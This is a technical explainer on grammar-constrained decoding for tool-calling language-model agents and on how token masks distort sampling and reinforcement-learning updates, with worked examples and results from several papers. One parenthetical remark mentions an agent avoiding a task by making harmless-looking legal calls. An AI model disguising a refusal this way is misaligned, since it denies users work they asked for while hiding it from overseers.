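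Masking takes little enough work per token that common programs for running language models, including vLLM and SGLang, now include masking engines such as XGrammar. Özgü and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal, but it depends on the grammar and the engine, so a trainer should measure it with the actual schema.

The preprocessing may matter more when training an agent. A fixed schema needs to be preprocessed only once, but a grammar that lists the current customer's orders changes with every customer, and perhaps after every tool response. The program can avoid repeating the work by compiling the fixed syntax once and checking the short list of order numbers separately.

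### Reasoning first, then a constrained call

The usual design leaves the reasoning free and turns the mask on only when the model writes the marker that opens a tool call.

This only works if the model can still write the marker. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, cites a failure reported in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*. A JSON schema applied to the model's entire output made the bracket that opens the tool-call tag illegal in every state. All the open-weight models tested went from always calling a tool to never calling one, and fine-tuning did not restore the calls. The outputs would still have passed a check for valid JSON.

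The format itself causes less drastic losses. Lee also cites *The Format Tax*, in which asking for JSON in the prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points and enforcing it during decoding lowered it by another 1.6. If those figures carry over to agents, removing the mask but keeping the instruction would leave most of the loss. However, *The Format Tax* warns against extending its results to function calling, because a constraint there affects which answers exist as well as how the model writes them.

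### Rules that change with the state

The grammar above contains two order numbers because this customer has two orders. An agent would normally get them from another tool, say `list_orders`. After each tool response, the program adds any order numbers in it to the `order` rule. The model then can't invent an order number, though it can still pick the wrong one.

Before the first response, the `order` rule has no values to allow. No legal call can begin with `refund(order=`, so the mask has to block `refund` from its first token. If the program checks order numbers only at that argument, the model will have no legal token to generate there.

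Grammars that depend on the input are common. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* presents grammars for 14 language tasks, and 13 of those tasks need an input-dependent one. In one task, a model must decide which entry in a knowledge base a name refers to. A fixed grammar would have to allow all 470,000 entries, while an input-dependent one allows only the candidates for that name, usually a few dozen.

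Whether an action is legal can also depend on what the agent has already done. *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) gives the example of a refund that becomes legal only after the agent has authenticated the customer and checked who owns the order. To enforce such a rule, the mask needs a record of completed steps as well as a list of identifiers.

State rules are more likely to be wrong than syntax rules, since they depend on records that may be out of date. Shihab and colleagues prove that when sampling is otherwise exact, the error from a wrong exclusion equals the share of legal probability that the rule wrongly removes. They measure the error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a stale list omits an order that should appear in 8 percent of legal rollouts, the error is exactly 0.08, regardless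 of how important those rollouts are.

### A legal way to decline

The grammar above explicitly includes a `none` option for requests that no tool fits. If the enum contained only tool names, the mask would set the probability of declining to zero, and the agent would have to call a tool every time. In training, it could then never learn that declining can bring a higher reward.

Adding a "None" option does not guarantee that the model will use it properly. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, tested four models on the reliability subset of MetaTool, a tool-selection benchmark. In this subset, no available tool suits the request, so the correct answer is "None". The constrained models had to fill a single JSON field from an enum that included "None". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

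| Model | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 66.2 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the enum biases the model towards naming a tool. That fits the results for Qwen2.5-3B, whose score rose from 55.3 to 80.3 percent on another subset, where it had to name one. It doesn't fit the results for the two Llama models, which declined correctly far more often under the constraint. The constrained models also had no room to write anything besides the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the enum.

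Lee separated these two changes. The study used 200 MetaTool requests twice, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once with that tool removed. Three small Qwen3 models received the requests in English and Korean, with identical prompts under three conditions:

- The model could write up to 256 tokens freely.
- Generation stopped at the end of the first line, with no mask.
- Generation stopped at the end of the first line, and a mask allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

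The prompt told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied. With five random seeds per condition, there were 36,000 requests in total. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first three columns of numbers cover requests with no suitable tool, and the last covers requests that needed one.

| Model and language | Effect of stopping early | Effect of adding the mask | Both | Both, when a tool was needed |
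|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

In four of the six cases, the constraint made the model clearly worse than free generation at declining requests its tools couldn't handle, and in no case did it make the model clearly better. It always helped when the request needed a tool. Overall accuracy rose by an average of 7.7 points because half the requests needed a tool. An agent that mostly receives requests its tools can't handle would therefore do worse than this average suggests.

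In the smallest model's Korean results, stopping early lowered the score by 20 points and the mask restored nearly all of them. Without the middle condition, these two effects would appear only as a net change of −0.5 points. Across the study, the mask turned 698 wrong outputs into correct refusals. Of these, 545 (78 percent) had contained no readable answer before, which fits Lee's conclusion that the mask repairs output without improving judgement. The other 153 apparently did contain a readable wrong answer, so the mask may have changed some decisions too.

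Most of the 4B model's very large gains came from stopping early, which contributed 53.7 points in English. The scoring rule counted an answer as wrong if it named two or more tools, so a correct answer could be marked wrong because its free-form explanation mentioned an alternative. A marker between the reasoning and the tool call would avoid this without cutting the reasoning short.

An exploratory analysis in the same study links the damage to legal mass. When the mask removed less than about 48 percent of the probability at the first token, the exact amount did not predict whether the model would stop declining correctly. Above that point, the amount was a strong predictor. All of these results come from small models on one benchmark, with no training under the mask.

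A trainer can run the same check in advance by sampling requests that no tool fits and comparing how often the agent declines with and without the mask. Training data should also include such requests and reward the agent for declining them. (An agent may also decline in disguise, by making harmless-looking legal calls to avoid a task.)

### Masking each token is not conditioning on legality

Masking a single choice preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the legal options. When a call consists of many tokens, masking preserves these ratios at each step but generally changes the ratios between the probabilities of complete legal calls.

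Özgü and colleagues show this with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts `00000` and every string that starts with 1, so 1 + 16 = 17 strings are legal. The model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each position, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. If a program discarded the illegal strings after sampling, each legal string would have probability 1/17.

A token mask gives a different result. Both 0 and 1 can start a legal string, so the mask leaves each with a probability of 1/2. After a 0, it blocks every 1, so the model has to write `00000`. That string therefore gets a probability of 1/2, more than eight times what it should have. The other 16 legal strings split the remaining half equally, at 1/32 each.

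In general, write P(w) for the probability that the unmasked model gives to a string w. Conditioning on legality gives each legal string the probability

Q(w) = P(w) / Σ P(w′)

where the sum runs over all legal strings w′. Masking gives it the probability

M(w) = P(w) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Zᵢ is the legal mass at step i, given the tokens already written. Both formulas give illegal strings a probability of zero.

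The first formula divides every string's probability by the same number, while the second divides it by the product of that string's own legal masses. The second formula therefore raises a string's probability most when the mask blocks the most probability along the way. For `00000`, the legal mass is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the next four, so the product is 1/16 and the probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, every legal mass is 1, so the probability stays at 1/32.

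*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this grammar and tested it on Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model produced one about 90 percent of the time without a mask but only 30 percent of the time with the mask, because `00000` took up so much of the probability.

The same thing happens with tool names. In *AdapTrack*, Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete code that computes the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave 57.44 percent of its probability to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, 19.21 percent to `linalg.matrix_rank`, the correct replacement, and 0.20 percent to `matrix_power`, which does something else.

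The mask could not block the token `matrix`, since other legal names also begin with it. After `matrix_`, the model put 99.59 percent of its probability on `rank`, which the mask blocked, leaving `power` as the most likely of the few remaining options. The mask thus raised the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.20 to 57.70 percent, while the correct function ended at 20.12 percent. An agent could make the same mistake whenever a retired tool has a name that starts like that of a tool still in use.

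The two distributions agree if, at each step, the model is equally likely to complete a legal action after any allowed token. The difference should be small when the schema has a short enum of distinctive names and the model nearly always writes the arguments correctly. It grows when the mask allows an early token that the model usually continues illegally.

### Correcting the distortion

Masking fails to condition the model exactly on legal output because it checks only whether a legal ending exists. Park and colleagues define the missing quantity, expected future grammaticality (c), as the probability that the model would finish with a legal string if left unmasked from this point on. Multiplying each token's probability by its c and rescaling gives exact conditioning.

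In the binary example, c is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1. The products are 1/32 and 16/32, which rescale to the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17. Computing c for a real model would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible endings, so practical methods have to estimate it or avoid computing it.

#### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues call the problem of sampling from Q "grammar-aligned decoding" and propose an algorithm for it, ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures). ASAp starts with ordinary masking, which in effect assumes that c is 1 for every token the mask allows. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask blocked and lowers its estimates of c for the prefixes of that sample. In the binary example, if the first sample is `00000`, the algorithm then has all the information it needs, and the second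 sample begins with 0 with probability 1/17.

A real grammar has far more branches. The estimates reach the right values only in the limit, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp slows down when the model makes many different errors, because it has to encounter each error before accounting for it.

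#### Adaptive rejection sampling

Plain rejection sampling draws whole strings from the unmasked model and discards the illegal ones. This samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on legality, but if only 1 percent of the strings drawn are legal, each legal one takes about 100 attempts.

The CARS algorithm of Parys and colleagues speeds this up by learning from each attempt. It stores illegal prefixes and their probabilities in a tree and excludes them from later attempts. Suppose a grammar accepts sums such as `1+0`, and the model writes `0++`. An older version of adaptive rejection would exclude only strings beginning with `0++`, which hold about 9 percent of the probability in the paper's example. CARS also excludes every other illegal token the model could have chosen at each step, such as a `+` at the start, and removes about 63 percent of the probability.

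Every accepted sample, including the first, follows Q exactly, because the algorithm removes only illegal strings and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the legal ones. The researchers compared it with other methods on a task where Llama-3.1-8B translated questions into database queries.

| Method | Correct queries | Samples per query |
|---|---|---|
| Token mask | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Plain rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
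| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Importance weighting with 10 samples | 56.7% | 10.00 |

Results varied by about one percentage point between runs, so the three corrections are hard to tell apart on accuracy. All clearly beat the mask. This was a fairly easy case, since about half the model's unmasked queries were already legal.

Harder grammars require more attempts. For one set of XML files, CARS needed 440 attempts to produce 100 legal samples, while plain rejection did not produce that many in 2,000. For one set of database test scripts, no exact method reached 100 legal samples within 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models. CARS works poorly when errors appear late and have no common beginning, because each failure then rules out very little.

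These figures also come from tasks that need many samples from one prompt. When a trainer draws only eight rollouts per prompt, far fewer later samples can benefit from the early failures. In a small pilot, Özgü and colleagues found that CARS rejected 44 to 62 percent of its attempts and took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return its first legal sample as their proposed learned correction. Each training update also makes the probabilities in the tree out of date, though the list of illegal beginnings stays correct unless the rules change.

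#### Importance weighting

Importance weighting samples with the ordinary mask and corrects afterwards. Each sample gets a weight proportional to Q(w) / M(w), which from the two formulas is simply

weight(w) = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ

The sampler has already computed these legal masses, so the weights take almost no extra computation. In the binary example, `00000` has a weight of 1/16 and every other legal string has a weight of 1. To get a single output, a program draws several samples and picks one with probability proportional to its weight.

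The extra computation comes from generating many samples. If the mask heavily favours poor strings, most samples get tiny weights and contribute little. In the PyTorch example, the weights are about 0.0035 for `matrix_power` and 0.95 for the correct function, but if a batch contained only `matrix_power`, the program would have nothing better to choose. The method in the table above uses a refined version that also resamples unfinished strings to avoid dead ends, and it still generates ten samples for each answer.

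#### Learned corrections and backtracking

Özgü and colleagues estimate c with a small separate model. They generate 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar, note which ones are legal, and train the model to predict legality from the parser state, lexer state and next token. During generation, a program adds the logarithm of the model's prediction for each allowed token to that token's logit. The mask still applies, so the output stays legal.

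The result was four to five times closer to Q than plain masking, measured by average KL divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking. The correction is approximate, though, and it describes one particular model. An agent in training changes with every update, so a trainer would have to refit the correction from time to time. (*AdapTrack* instead backtracks when the mask blocks most of the probability, and *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model itself to fit the grammar.)

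#### Whole rollouts and other kinds of model

The distortion can recur across calls even if each call is sampled perfectly. An early call may lead to a state in which the model will probably break a rule later, just as an early token may lead to a bad ending. Shihab and colleagues conditioned entire rollouts on legality, using workflows small enough to list every outcome. Masking with full knowledge of the current state still produced a distribution with a total variation distance of up to 0.97 from the target, where the maximum is 1. Their exact method matched the target, but the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and it was no more efficient than ordinary CARS with the tool responses included in the text.

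Diffusion language models have a more basic problem, because they fill in several positions at once and a separate mask for each position can allow illegal combinations. If the legal strings are `1.` and `.1`, for example, either position can hold a full stop, so separate masks would also allow `..`. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, sample all positions together from the legal combinations. This raised one model's score on a function-calling benchmark from 63.9 to 71.5 percent when it always chose the most likely tokens, and from 22.3 to 69.0 percent when it sampled at random, and added less than 5 percent to the running time. The method is exact within each round of filling in, but not for the whole process.

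### Skewed rollouts as training data

None of these experiments compared an agent trained on distorted rollouts with one trained on corrected rollouts, but the formulas show how the data would differ. In a group of eight rollouts from the binary example, the mask produces `00000` four times on average, while conditioning produces it about once in every two groups. The masked rollouts would therefore badly misrepresent how the model behaves when it acts legally.

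The harm depends on how the trainer uses the data. If the model is trained to imitate its own legal outputs, it will learn to write `00000` about half the time, and `matrix_power` more often than the function it originally favoured. Filtering for correct results can remove these examples if the check detects the difference, but filtering for legality can't, because they are all legal.

During reinforcement learning, a call to `matrix_power` that fails the task gets a negative advantage, and the update lowers the probability of `matrix` along with the tokens after it. The agent can therefore learn to avoid opening tokens that lead to bad calls under the mask. This takes rollouts, however, and the agent learns the wrong thing if the reward doesn't distinguish the forced call from the intended one.

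The skew also affects averages. If strings starting with 1 earn a reward of 1 and `00000` earns 0, the average reward is 0.5 under masking but 16/17, or about 0.94, under conditioning. Weighting each masked rollout by its product of legal masses recovers the conditioned average, but the estimate is less precise. By a standard measure of effective sample size, 32 weighted rollouts are equivalent to about 18 unweighted ones.

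Weights become more uneven in longer rollouts because every masked token in every call multiplies the weight by another factor. If the factors in each of 20 calls multiply to 0.5, the rollout's weight is about one in a million. It may therefore be better to correct each call separately, which restores the model's preferences among legal calls in each state but does not condition the whole rollout on legality. Either correction requires the sampler to save the total probability of the legal tokens at each masked position, since the finished text does not contain it.

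## Computing the update when sampling was masked

To update the network after a masked rollout, the policy-gradient formula needs the probability of each sampled action. Each action has two probabilities, the one the network gave it and the higher one it had after the mask removed the illegal actions. Training code can easily use the wrong one, usually without any error message.

### Why the masked gradient is valid

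A mask looks like outside interference with the policy, so it isn't obvious that the policy gradient still applies. Huang and Ontañón prove that it does by treating the mask as part of the policy:

1. In any state, the network outputs a logit for each action, and each logit is a differentiable function of the parameters θ.
2. The mask passes a legal action's logit through unchanged and replaces an illegal action's logit with a constant. The state decides which of these happens, and θ has no influence on it. Both operations are therefore differentiable in θ.
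3. The softmax is differentiable as well, so the masked probabilities are differentiable functions of θ that sum to one.
4. The policy gradient theorem holds for any differentiable policy, as long as the agent samples its actions from that policy. The masked policy, written π′ here, meets both conditions.

The correct update for a masked agent is therefore the usual formula with π′ in place of π:

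∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π′(aₜ | sₜ) ]

For a language model, the update improves the token-masked distribution M from the previous section, which is skewed towards strings like `00000`. The proof does not show that a masked agent learns faster. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that earlier theory established only that masking preserves the policy gradient theorem.

In Huang and Ontañón's example, four actions have equal logits and the third is illegal. Suppose the agent samples the first action and gets a reward of 1, with no baseline. The gradient for the first action's logit is 1 minus that action's probability, and the gradient for each other action's logit is the negative of that other action's probability.

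| | Action 1 (sampled) | Action 2 | Action 3 (illegal) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with unmasked probabilities | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient with masked probabilities | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.25 | 0.08 |

In a real network, the illegal action's logit may still drift under the mask, because all the logits share weights.

### What unmasked scoring adds

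Unmasked scoring samples from π′ but uses π in the formula. For a legal action, the two differ only by the legal mass Z, since π(a) = Z × π′(a). Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

∇ log π(a) = ∇ log π′(a) + ∇ log Z

The last row of the table is ∇ log Z. It raises the three legal logits slightly and lowers the illegal one.

The trainer multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by the advantage A, so unmasked scoring adds A × ∇ log Z to the correct update, where Z is the total probability the unmasked policy gives to legal actions. This extra term raises Z when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. If the shop's agent makes a legal refund to the wrong order and the advantage is negative, unmasked scoring makes that call less likely but also makes illegal calls more likely in the same situation.

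With a good baseline, these pushes cancel on average when the agent makes a single decision. Suppose two legal actions are equally likely under the mask and earn rewards of 1 and 0, so the baseline is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. Z is the same whichever action the agent samples, so on average half the samples add 0.5 × ∇ log Z and the other half subtract it, leaving only noise. Without a baseline, and with rewards that are never negative, the legal mass would tend to rise.

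The cancellation fails for token sequences if every token gets the same advantage, as in GRPO. The probability of a whole string w splits in the same way:

log P(w) = log M(w) + log Z₁ + log Z₂ + … + log Zₙ

Each legal mass after the first depends on the tokens already written, so different rollouts change different legal masses. In the binary example, suppose `00000` earns 0 and the legal strings that start with 1 earn 1. Half the masked rollouts are of each kind, so the baseline is 0.5. The four positions after an opening 0 occur only in rollouts that earn 0, which have an advantage of −0.5. Unmasked scoring therefore lowers the legal mass at those positions, and the network becomes more likely to break the grammar after an opening 0. If `00000` earned 1 and the others earned 0, the legal mass at those positions would rise instead.

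With masked scoring, those four positions contribute no gradient, because each has only one legal token, whose masked probability is 1 whatever the network outputs. The agent learns only from the first digit, where it had a choice.

A baseline for each position would restore the cancellation. A value network that estimates the reward from the text so far would predict a reward of 0 after an opening 0, and the advantage there would also be 0. PPO normally uses such a network, but its estimates are imperfect, especially early in training.

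Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same decomposition by another route. Their theorem states that the masked gradient minus the unmasked one equals

E[ Σₜ (Aₜ / Zₜ) × Σ ∇π(a | sₜ) ]

where the inner sum runs over illegal actions. The probabilities of legal and illegal actions sum to one, so the inner sum is −∇Zₜ and the whole expression is −Aₜ∇ log Zₜ, as above.

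Hou and colleagues conclude that unmasked scoring optimises the masked agent's reward minus a weight times the total probability of illegal actions. But the weight that makes the two sides equal is A/Z, which has the same sign as the advantage. It therefore discourages illegal actions after a good result and encourages them after a bad one, whereas a fixed penalty would always discourage them. They also argue that the equivalence makes unmasked scoring safe from instability. That doesn't follow, because rewriting an update as two terms does not limit its size, and in the μRTS experiments described earlier this update changed the policy far more than masked scoring did.

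Still, their own agents trained with unmasked scoring on μRTS kept a return of about 30 when the mask was removed, so the agents had learned to avoid illegal actions, possibly because a value network lags behind an improving agent. Its predictions are then too low, so the advantages average above zero and the total probability of legal actions rises.

Unmasked scoring is correct for rollouts from an exact sampler, such as rejection sampling or CARS. These methods sample from Q, which is P(w) divided by C, the total probability of all legal strings. C depends on the prompt but not on w, so using an average over the prompt's rollouts as a baseline cancels C's gradient in expectation. The correct formula therefore depends on how the sampler enforced the grammar, which can't be determined from the finished text.

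### Ratios that start in the wrong place

Trainers usually collect a large batch of rollouts and make several updates from it. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the importance ratio r, the probability of the sampled action under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Before any update, the ratio should be 1. Both algorithms then maximise

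min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip keeps r within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, a good action stops receiving gradient once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and a bad one once its probability has fallen by 20 percent.

Suppose the model gives two legal tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 0.7 goes to illegal tokens. Under the mask, the first token has a probability of 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.667. The sampler draws it and records 0.667. The training program, which doesn't apply the mask, recomputes the probability as 0.2. The ratio is 0.3 before any weight has changed. The second token would give the same wrong ratio, because the initial ratio always equals the total probability of the legal tokens.

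If the advantage is positive, r × A is the smaller term, so the gradient has only 30 percent of its proper strength. The clip also no longer limits the change as intended, because the gradient continues until the ratio reaches 1.2, which lets the token's unmasked probability rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

If the advantage is negative, r × A is −0.3|A| and the clipped term is −0.8|A|. The formula takes the lower value, −0.8|A|, which is constant, so the gradient is zero. At these positions, the agent therefore learns weakly from its good legal calls and not at all from its bad ones.

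The opposite mistake can also happen, when the sampling program records a token's unmasked probability but the training program applies the mask. The table shows all four combinations for the first token, before any update.

| Trainer computes | Sampler recorded | Ratio | Gradient if A > 0 | Gradient if A < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked (0.667) | Masked (0.667) | 1 | Full | Full |
| Unmasked (0.2) | Unmasked (0.2) | 1 | Full, and raises legal mass | Full, and lowers legal mass |
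| Unmasked (0.2) | Masked (0.667) | 0.3 | 30 percent | None |
| Masked (0.667) | Unmasked (0.2) | 3.3 | None | 3.3 times too strong |

The second row is ordinary unmasked scoring, and its ratio becomes wrong once the policy is updated. If an update raises the probabilities of the two legal tokens from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.15, the agent still chooses between them at the same rates, so the masked ratio is still 1. The unmasked ratio is 1.5, so PPO clips the samples with positive advantage as though the agent had become 50% more likely to choose those tokens.

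The size of the error depends on the legal mass. At 0.9, the mismatch in the third row weakens the update by 10 percent and clips nothing at first. Below 0.8, clipping starts to remove bad samples from the update. A model that already writes nearly perfect calls might therefore train normally with this bug, while one that depends more on the mask would lose much of its training signal.

Hou and colleagues deliberately use the ratio from the third row because they want to improve the unmasked policy with data from the masked one. For a single decision sampled from the masked policy, π / π′ is the correct weight. On μRTS, this version scored best after the mask was removed. Clipping complicates the explanation, because wherever the total probability of legal actions starts below 1 − ε, only samples with positive advantage contribute at first. These samples make the sampled action more probable,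 and the added probability tends to come partly from illegal actions.

### Saving the mask with the rollout

Top-k and top-p sampling caused a milder form of this problem in language-model training before grammars were added. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities, as a legality mask does. They are useful in training because they prevent very unlikely tokens from being sampled and becoming targets for the update.

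DeepSeek (2025), in its technical report on the DeepSeek-V3.2 model, notes that this truncation gives the sampling policy and the updated policy different sets of actions, which breaks the assumptions behind the importance ratio and destabilises training. Its remedy, called Keep Sampling Mask, has three steps:

1. At every position, the sampler saves the set of tokens that survived the truncation.
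2. During training, the program removes all other tokens from the current policy at that position and rescales the rest.
3. It computes the ratio from these two truncated probabilities.

The ratio then starts at 1, as in the first row of the table. DeepSeek writes that top-p sampling with saved masks kept the model's language consistent during training, but its description gives no figures for this or for the gain in stability.

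The same logic applies to grammar masks, where the error can be much larger. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps at least 95 percent of the probability, so the uncorrected ratio at one position starts no lower than 0.95. A grammar mask may keep less than 1 percent, in which case the ratio starts below 0.01.

The two kinds of mask also differ in whether the trainer can rebuild them. A top-p set depends on the model's weights at the time of sampling, so recomputing it after an update could give a different set, possibly one without the sampled token. A pure syntax mask depends only on the text and the schema, so the training program can run the parser again. To rebuild a mask that includes order numbers from the shop's records, the program also needs the list as it stood when the agent acted. Saving one bit per token for a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 16 kilobytes per position, so storing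 the list and rerunning the parser may be more efficient in long rollouts.

If the sampler uses both a grammar and top-p, the trainer needs the set of tokens that remain after both are applied. The order matters because top-p computed before the grammar may keep no legal token.

Omitting the sampling mask during training can also trigger safeguards meant for other errors. Sampling and training programs often give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. DeepSeek therefore drops a rollout from the loss if its advantage is negative and the average of log(π_old / π) over its tokens exceeds a threshold, where π_old is the probability that the sampler returned. If legal tokens hold 0.3 of the unmasked probability, a masked position contributes log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. If 40 of a rollout's 400 tokens are at such positions, the average rises by 0.12, and the filter may drop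 a failed rollout merely because it contains tool calls.

In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues show that standard bounds on the error from such mismatches grow with the square of the rollout's length. Their own bounds grow more slowly but depend on the largest divergence at any single token. Token-by-token clipping can't control that divergence, so they use a stricter rule and drop the whole rollout if any token's divergence exceeds a threshold. This makes sense for small, unavoidable differences between programs. But if the update omits a grammar mask that was used in sampling, the rule could discard most of the rollouts that contain a constrained call.

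### Checking the training code

For game agents, Stable Baselines3's *Maskable PPO* implements PPO with invalid-action masking. Language-model training often uses one program to generate text and another to compute the update. Turning on constrained decoding in the first doesn't automatically apply the mask in the second.

A single batch, with no weight updates, is enough to check whether the sampler and the trainer both apply the mask. Where the grammar allows exactly one token, the masked probability is 1, so its logarithm is 0. If the sampler's recorded log-probability and the trainer's recomputed one are both 0, both use the mask. If both are below 0, the trainer is scoring without the mask, which the ratio alone would not reveal. If only one is 0, the ratio is wrong. Small numerical differences between the two programs are normal, so the check is clearest where the unmasked model strongly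 preferred an illegal token.

### GrammarRL's deliberate use of unmasked scores

*GrammarRL*, from September 2026, trains language models on masked rollouts but deliberately uses unmasked probabilities in the update. The paper argues that rescaling hides useful information. If the only legal token at some position has an unmasked probability of 0.01, its masked log-probability is 0, the same as for a token with an unmasked probability of 1. Its unmasked log-probability is −4.6, which shows that the grammar forced a token the model was unlikely to choose.

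The method needs no correct answers. For each input, the model samples three outputs under the grammar, and a beam search, which keeps three partial outputs at once and returns the most likely complete one, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores every output in two ways. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input. The reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the output, so it is higher when the output preserves more of the input's content. The training reward weights the two equally after scaling them to a similar spread.

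Each output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. The loss multiplies this advantage by the output's unmasked log-probability and adds a small penalty for drifting from the frozen copy. The loss has no importance ratio, so the wrong starting ratios described above can't arise.

The extra legal-mass term arises here in a mild form. The four advantages in a group always sum to zero, and the legal mass at the first token is the same for all four outputs, so the term's effect there cancels exactly. At later positions, the term raises the legal mass along the better outputs and lowers it along the worse ones. This fits the method's aim of making the model prefer beginnings that the grammar lets it finish well. The loss also treats the beam-search output as a sample, although the policy did not draw it at random, so the update is not strictly an unbiased policy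 gradient.

The experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks:

- Translating English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language, from a vocabulary of 16,120.
- Sorting scientific abstracts into 7 fields and 134 subfields.
- Extracting names of people, places and organisations from news sentences.

The table gives scores out of 100. The grammar mask was on throughout, and "greedy" means always taking the most likely legal token.

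| Task | Model | Untrained, greedy | Untrained, beam search | Trained, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Training improved greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points. Gains ranged from 1.0 point for the smallest model on abstracts to 22.8 points for the same model on glosses. On names, plain beam search with the untrained model did better than greedy decoding with the trained model at every size, though it takes about three times as much computation per output. Training with only one of the two rewards sometimes made the model worse, partly because each reward can favour degenerate outputs.

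The gains are real, but the experiments don't show that unmasked scoring caused them. The ablations vary the reward mix, the number of samples and the beam width, but not the scoring rule. Each configuration was trained only once, so the reported spread reflects different test sets rather than different runs. A new grammar requires new training, which took roughly 5 to 18 hours on one H100 processor, a serious limit for an agent whose tools change often. None of the tasks involves several steps or a response from an environment.

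### Entropy under a mask

A trainer who adds an entropy bonus must also choose whether to compute it from the masked or the unmasked policy. Hou and colleagues use the masked policy in all three of their algorithms, even those that otherwise use unmasked probabilities.

A language model's masked and unmasked entropy can differ greatly. If two tokens out of 128,256 are legal, the masked entropy can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The unmasked entropy can reach 11.8, when every token is equally likely and the two legal tokens have a combined probability of about one in 64,000. An entropy bonus on the unmasked policy would therefore push it strongly towards illegal tokens. The mask would prevent the agent from sampling them, so the damage wouldn't show in its behaviour during training.

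Masked entropy is zero wherever the grammar allows only one token, which happens often in tool calls. A stricter schema therefore lowers the average entropy over a rollout even if the model's unmasked probabilities haven't changed, and the drop can make it look as if the policy has stopped exploring. Averaging only over positions with at least two legal tokens makes the measure less misleading.

If the program sets illegal logits to minus infinity, the entropy formula multiplies zero by minus infinity, which computers treat as undefined, so the code has to set those terms to zero. If it uses a large negative constant instead and no action is legal, every action gets the same logit, and the softmax makes all the illegal actions equally likely. Hou and colleagues suggest adding an action that does nothing and is always legal.

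### Training on the tokens the model wrote

All of this assumes that the trainer scores the same tokens the model sampled. *Agentic RL* (Gallouédec and Rasul, 2026) describes how the usual loop for tool-using models breaks that assumption. After each turn, the program decodes the model's tokens into text to check for a tool call. It stores the parsed call in a list of messages, adds the tool's response, and converts the whole list back into tokens for the next turn or the final update.

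Decoding sampled tokens into text and then tokenising that text doesn't always return the same tokens. The model might write "hello" as `he` and `llo`, while the tokeniser would encode the word as one token. Parsing and rewriting a JSON call can also change its spacing or the order of its arguments, or turn `false` into `False`. The update then applies to tokens the model never sampled, and the code may run normally apart from an occasional spike in the loss.

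Grammar masks may make this worse because, as the previous section explained, they can force the model to write a legal call in unusual tokens, which are the most likely to change on re-encoding. If a saved mask is then applied to a different token from the one it was saved for, that token may have a masked probability of zero, and its log-probability becomes minus infinity or a huge negative number. A simple safeguard is to check, before each update, that every constrained token is allowed by its own saved mask.

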